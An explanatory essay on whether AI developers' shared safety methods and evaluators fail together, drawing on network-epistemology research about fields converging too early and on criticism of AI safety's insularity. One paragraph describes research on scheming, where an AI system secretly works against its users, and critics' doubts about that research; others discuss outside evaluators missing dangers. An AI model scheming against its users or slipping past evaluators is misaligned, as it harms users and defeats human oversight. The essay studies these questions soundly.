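Let q be the chance that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and assume that if it isn't enough, a catastrophe happens only if all five methods fail. The risk is then close to 41% × q with five different methods and 10% with one common method. Different methods are therefore safer only if q is below about 24%.

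The common method might also be better than the ones it replaced. If the developers could all adopt one with only a 2% chance of failing, using different methods would be safer only if q were below about 5%. A widely used method gets more scrutiny too. But when someone finds a flaw in it, everyone has to fix it at once, as users of the cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses now have to do.

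Developers already share a training method and an outside evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can go wrong in the same way at every company if the people judging a model's answers can't recognize a harmful one. METR evaluates models inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a danger its tests miss could go unnoticed at both.

Systems built with the same basic method can still differ. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they found different weaknesses, so some of their failures are probably independent, though nobody has measured how many. If five companies relied on only two independent methods, each with a 10% chance of failing, there would be a 19% chance of at least one failure and a 1% chance that everything failed. Counting companies therefore overstates how much protection their variety gives.

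### How researchers can give up too early

Developers choose their safety methods partly based on what other researchers find. In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), sharing more results can make a field more likely to choose wrongly. Zollman begins with four medical researchers who know the success rate of an established treatment but don't know whether a new one is better or worse. Each studies whichever treatment seems more promising, but only work on the new treatment gives information about whether it is better.

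Suppose the new treatment really is better. Researchers C and D think it probably is, so they test it, while A and B keep working on the old one. By bad luck, both tests come out slightly against the new treatment. A worse treatment would produce such a result 60% of the time, and a better one 40% of the time. The researchers then share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| Researcher | Confidence in the new treatment before | Confidence after seeing both results |
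|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the group never discovers its mistake. If D had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56% confident and would have run another test. Two such unlucky results have a 16% chance of occurring, so this outcome is not rare.

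Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In each round, researchers work with the option that seems better to them, see the results of the researchers they are connected to, and update their beliefs. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results, while in a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of the two beside them. A simulation ends when everyone has abandoned the better option or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

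In 10,000 runs of each network, complete networks settled much faster but more often on the wrong option. In a complete network, a streak of bad luck discourages everyone at once, whereas in a ring it discourages only a few people, and someone further round keeps testing. When only one researcher in a group of six was still working on the better option, a highly connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable group to have nobody working on it in the next round.

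In this model, a group can get stuck with the worse method only by abandoning a new one that is better. If the new method is worse, the people who use it keep getting poor results and eventually go back to the old one. AI developers can't rely on this correction, because a safety method might work well on today's models and fail for the first time on one powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Researchers usually have more than two options, and someone who makes only small improvements to one solution may get stuck when a very different one would be better. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups whose members copied better solutions from the people they were connected to, or else tried small changes to their own. When everyone could see everyone else's solutions, the group quickly settled on the same one. Groups whose members could see only their neighbors' solutions improved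 more slowly but did better in the long run, because they explored a wider range of solutions before they agreed.

### How often less communication helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found, however, that keeping researchers apart helps only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better option's success rate but held constant the number of researchers, at ten, and the trials each ran per round, at 1,000. The ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5%.

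Isolation also mattered less in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. Isolation made a real difference only when the group was small, it collected little data in each round, and the two options were almost equally good.

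Those conditions are unusual, but research on catastrophic AI risk may come close to meeting them. Few groups can study the most capable models from the inside, and nobody has data on how well different methods control a system far more capable than people. Evidence about everyday failures, such as leaked data or bad advice, is much easier to collect, so isolation helps little there. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that such simple models match real research communities only loosely.

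They also suggest better remedies than hiding good data. Some researchers can keep testing an approach that looks unpromising, and a field can demand more evidence before it drops one. Both keep alternatives under study while everyone sees all the results. Rosenstock and colleagues add that, in related models, well-connected networks do better when some participants are only trying to win others over to their own view. A company that wants its product to look safe may be such a participant, and it can mislead people more easily if they rarely hear from anyone else.

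Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments, each with 16 people trying to solve a complex problem. In every network, each participant could see the choices and scores of three others. The researchers varied who was connected to whom, so that information crossed the group in fewer steps in some networks than in others. They had chosen a problem that earlier work suggested would favor slower networks, but the faster ones did better. Because the number of connections stayed the same, the experiment shows the effect of faster communication across a group, rather than of letting everyone see everything.

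Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, compared those extremes. They gave a data science problem to 180 people, in groups where either everyone was connected to everyone else or the members were connected in a ring. They found that the rings produced better solutions in every trial, both at best and on average.

How people use what they see may explain part of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which dense networks did better when people copied the most common solution they saw, and sparse networks did better when people copied the most successful one. Mason (2011) described a related conflict in an experimental game, in which players gained individually by copying good solutions but helped their group more by exploring.

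*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds that people can collaborate by combining their ideas to find solutions that none would have reached alone. In its simulations, dense networks did better when people mostly collaborated and worse when they mostly copied. Groups that collaborated first and copied later did well on both their best and their average result. By analogy, developers may learn more from working together on an unsolved safety problem than from adopting what the leading company has already published.

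People can also share facts without sharing explanations. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), groups of 16 people collected information about a problem and proposed solutions. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also in contact with one another, people found more varied information but came up with less varied theories. This suggests that developers should share reports of what went wrong widely, but let several groups work out the causes separately before comparing answers. The reports would still have to leave out details that could speed up capability work.

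### How closely knit AI safety research is

AI safety has many of the features that make a field likely to agree too soon. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small community of researchers, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose friends, partners and former colleagues often work at the companies they study or for the organizations that fund them. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies.

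Much of the money also comes from a few sources with ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from inside the same network.

Researchers in this community often publish on their own forums, without the review by outside experts that academic journals require. They have good reasons, because review can take months and is often poor. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported that one reason researchers gave him for avoiding academic venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

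Critics think the field has already crowded into a few topics. One is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behavior by how its internal parts work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the topic "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Language researchers outside the community complained that newcomers to the topic were rediscovering existing methods.

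Another group of researchers criticized studies of scheming, which is when an AI system secretly works against its users. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers, and that these authors already expected extremely capable AI soon, which may lead them to read too much into odd behavior. They compared this to research 50 years ago on ape language, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes were too ready to see it. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stronger evidence about it.

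Transformer's examples show that people in the field are closely connected, but that doesn't make the field's conclusions wrong. The community's history also counts in its favor. Until recently most academics dismissed worries about existential risk from AI as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, but a small group kept studying them. If its members had deferred to the rest of computer science, they might have given up before they had much evidence. Isolation protected their idea, as distance protects the better option in Zollman's ring.

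So a close-knit group can add variety to science as a whole even if its members think alike. That benefit shrinks as its ideas spread to the companies that build the most powerful systems. Other researchers can ignore a mistake made by a small group on the edge of a field, but few people are in a position to correct one that the leading developers all build on.

### What rivals and outside critics add

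Defenders of closer coordination can reply that AI developers have many critics. Rival companies gain customers by being right where a competitor is wrong, and they don't always follow one another. Google DeepMind, for example, cut back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability while many young researchers were still taking it up. Academics such as Krueger criticize the community from outside, and many more people want to join it. Applications to one of its main training programs rose about twentyfold in three years.

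More people don't necessarily bring more independent opinions, though. If newcomers learn from the same mentors and apply to the same funders, they may soon share assumptions. Rival companies hire from one another and face similar pressure to release their models, so they can all be too optimistic for the same reason. Academics have more freedom to disagree, but they usually can't examine unreleased models, where the first signs of a new danger are likely to appear.

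Companies also control part of what their critics can see. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company held claims about AI's drawbacks to a much higher standard than claims about how good it would be. If several companies did the same, each would give outsiders a misleadingly reassuring picture, and comparing the companies would not reveal the problem.

Coordination can protect independent judgement if developers plan for it. OpenAI has agreements with four outside evaluators. If each has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.16%. If the other three read the first one's verdict and defer to it, the chance rises to 20%. If each evaluator records a verdict before seeing the others', they can then compare evidence and learn from one another while keeping most of the benefit of having four evaluators.
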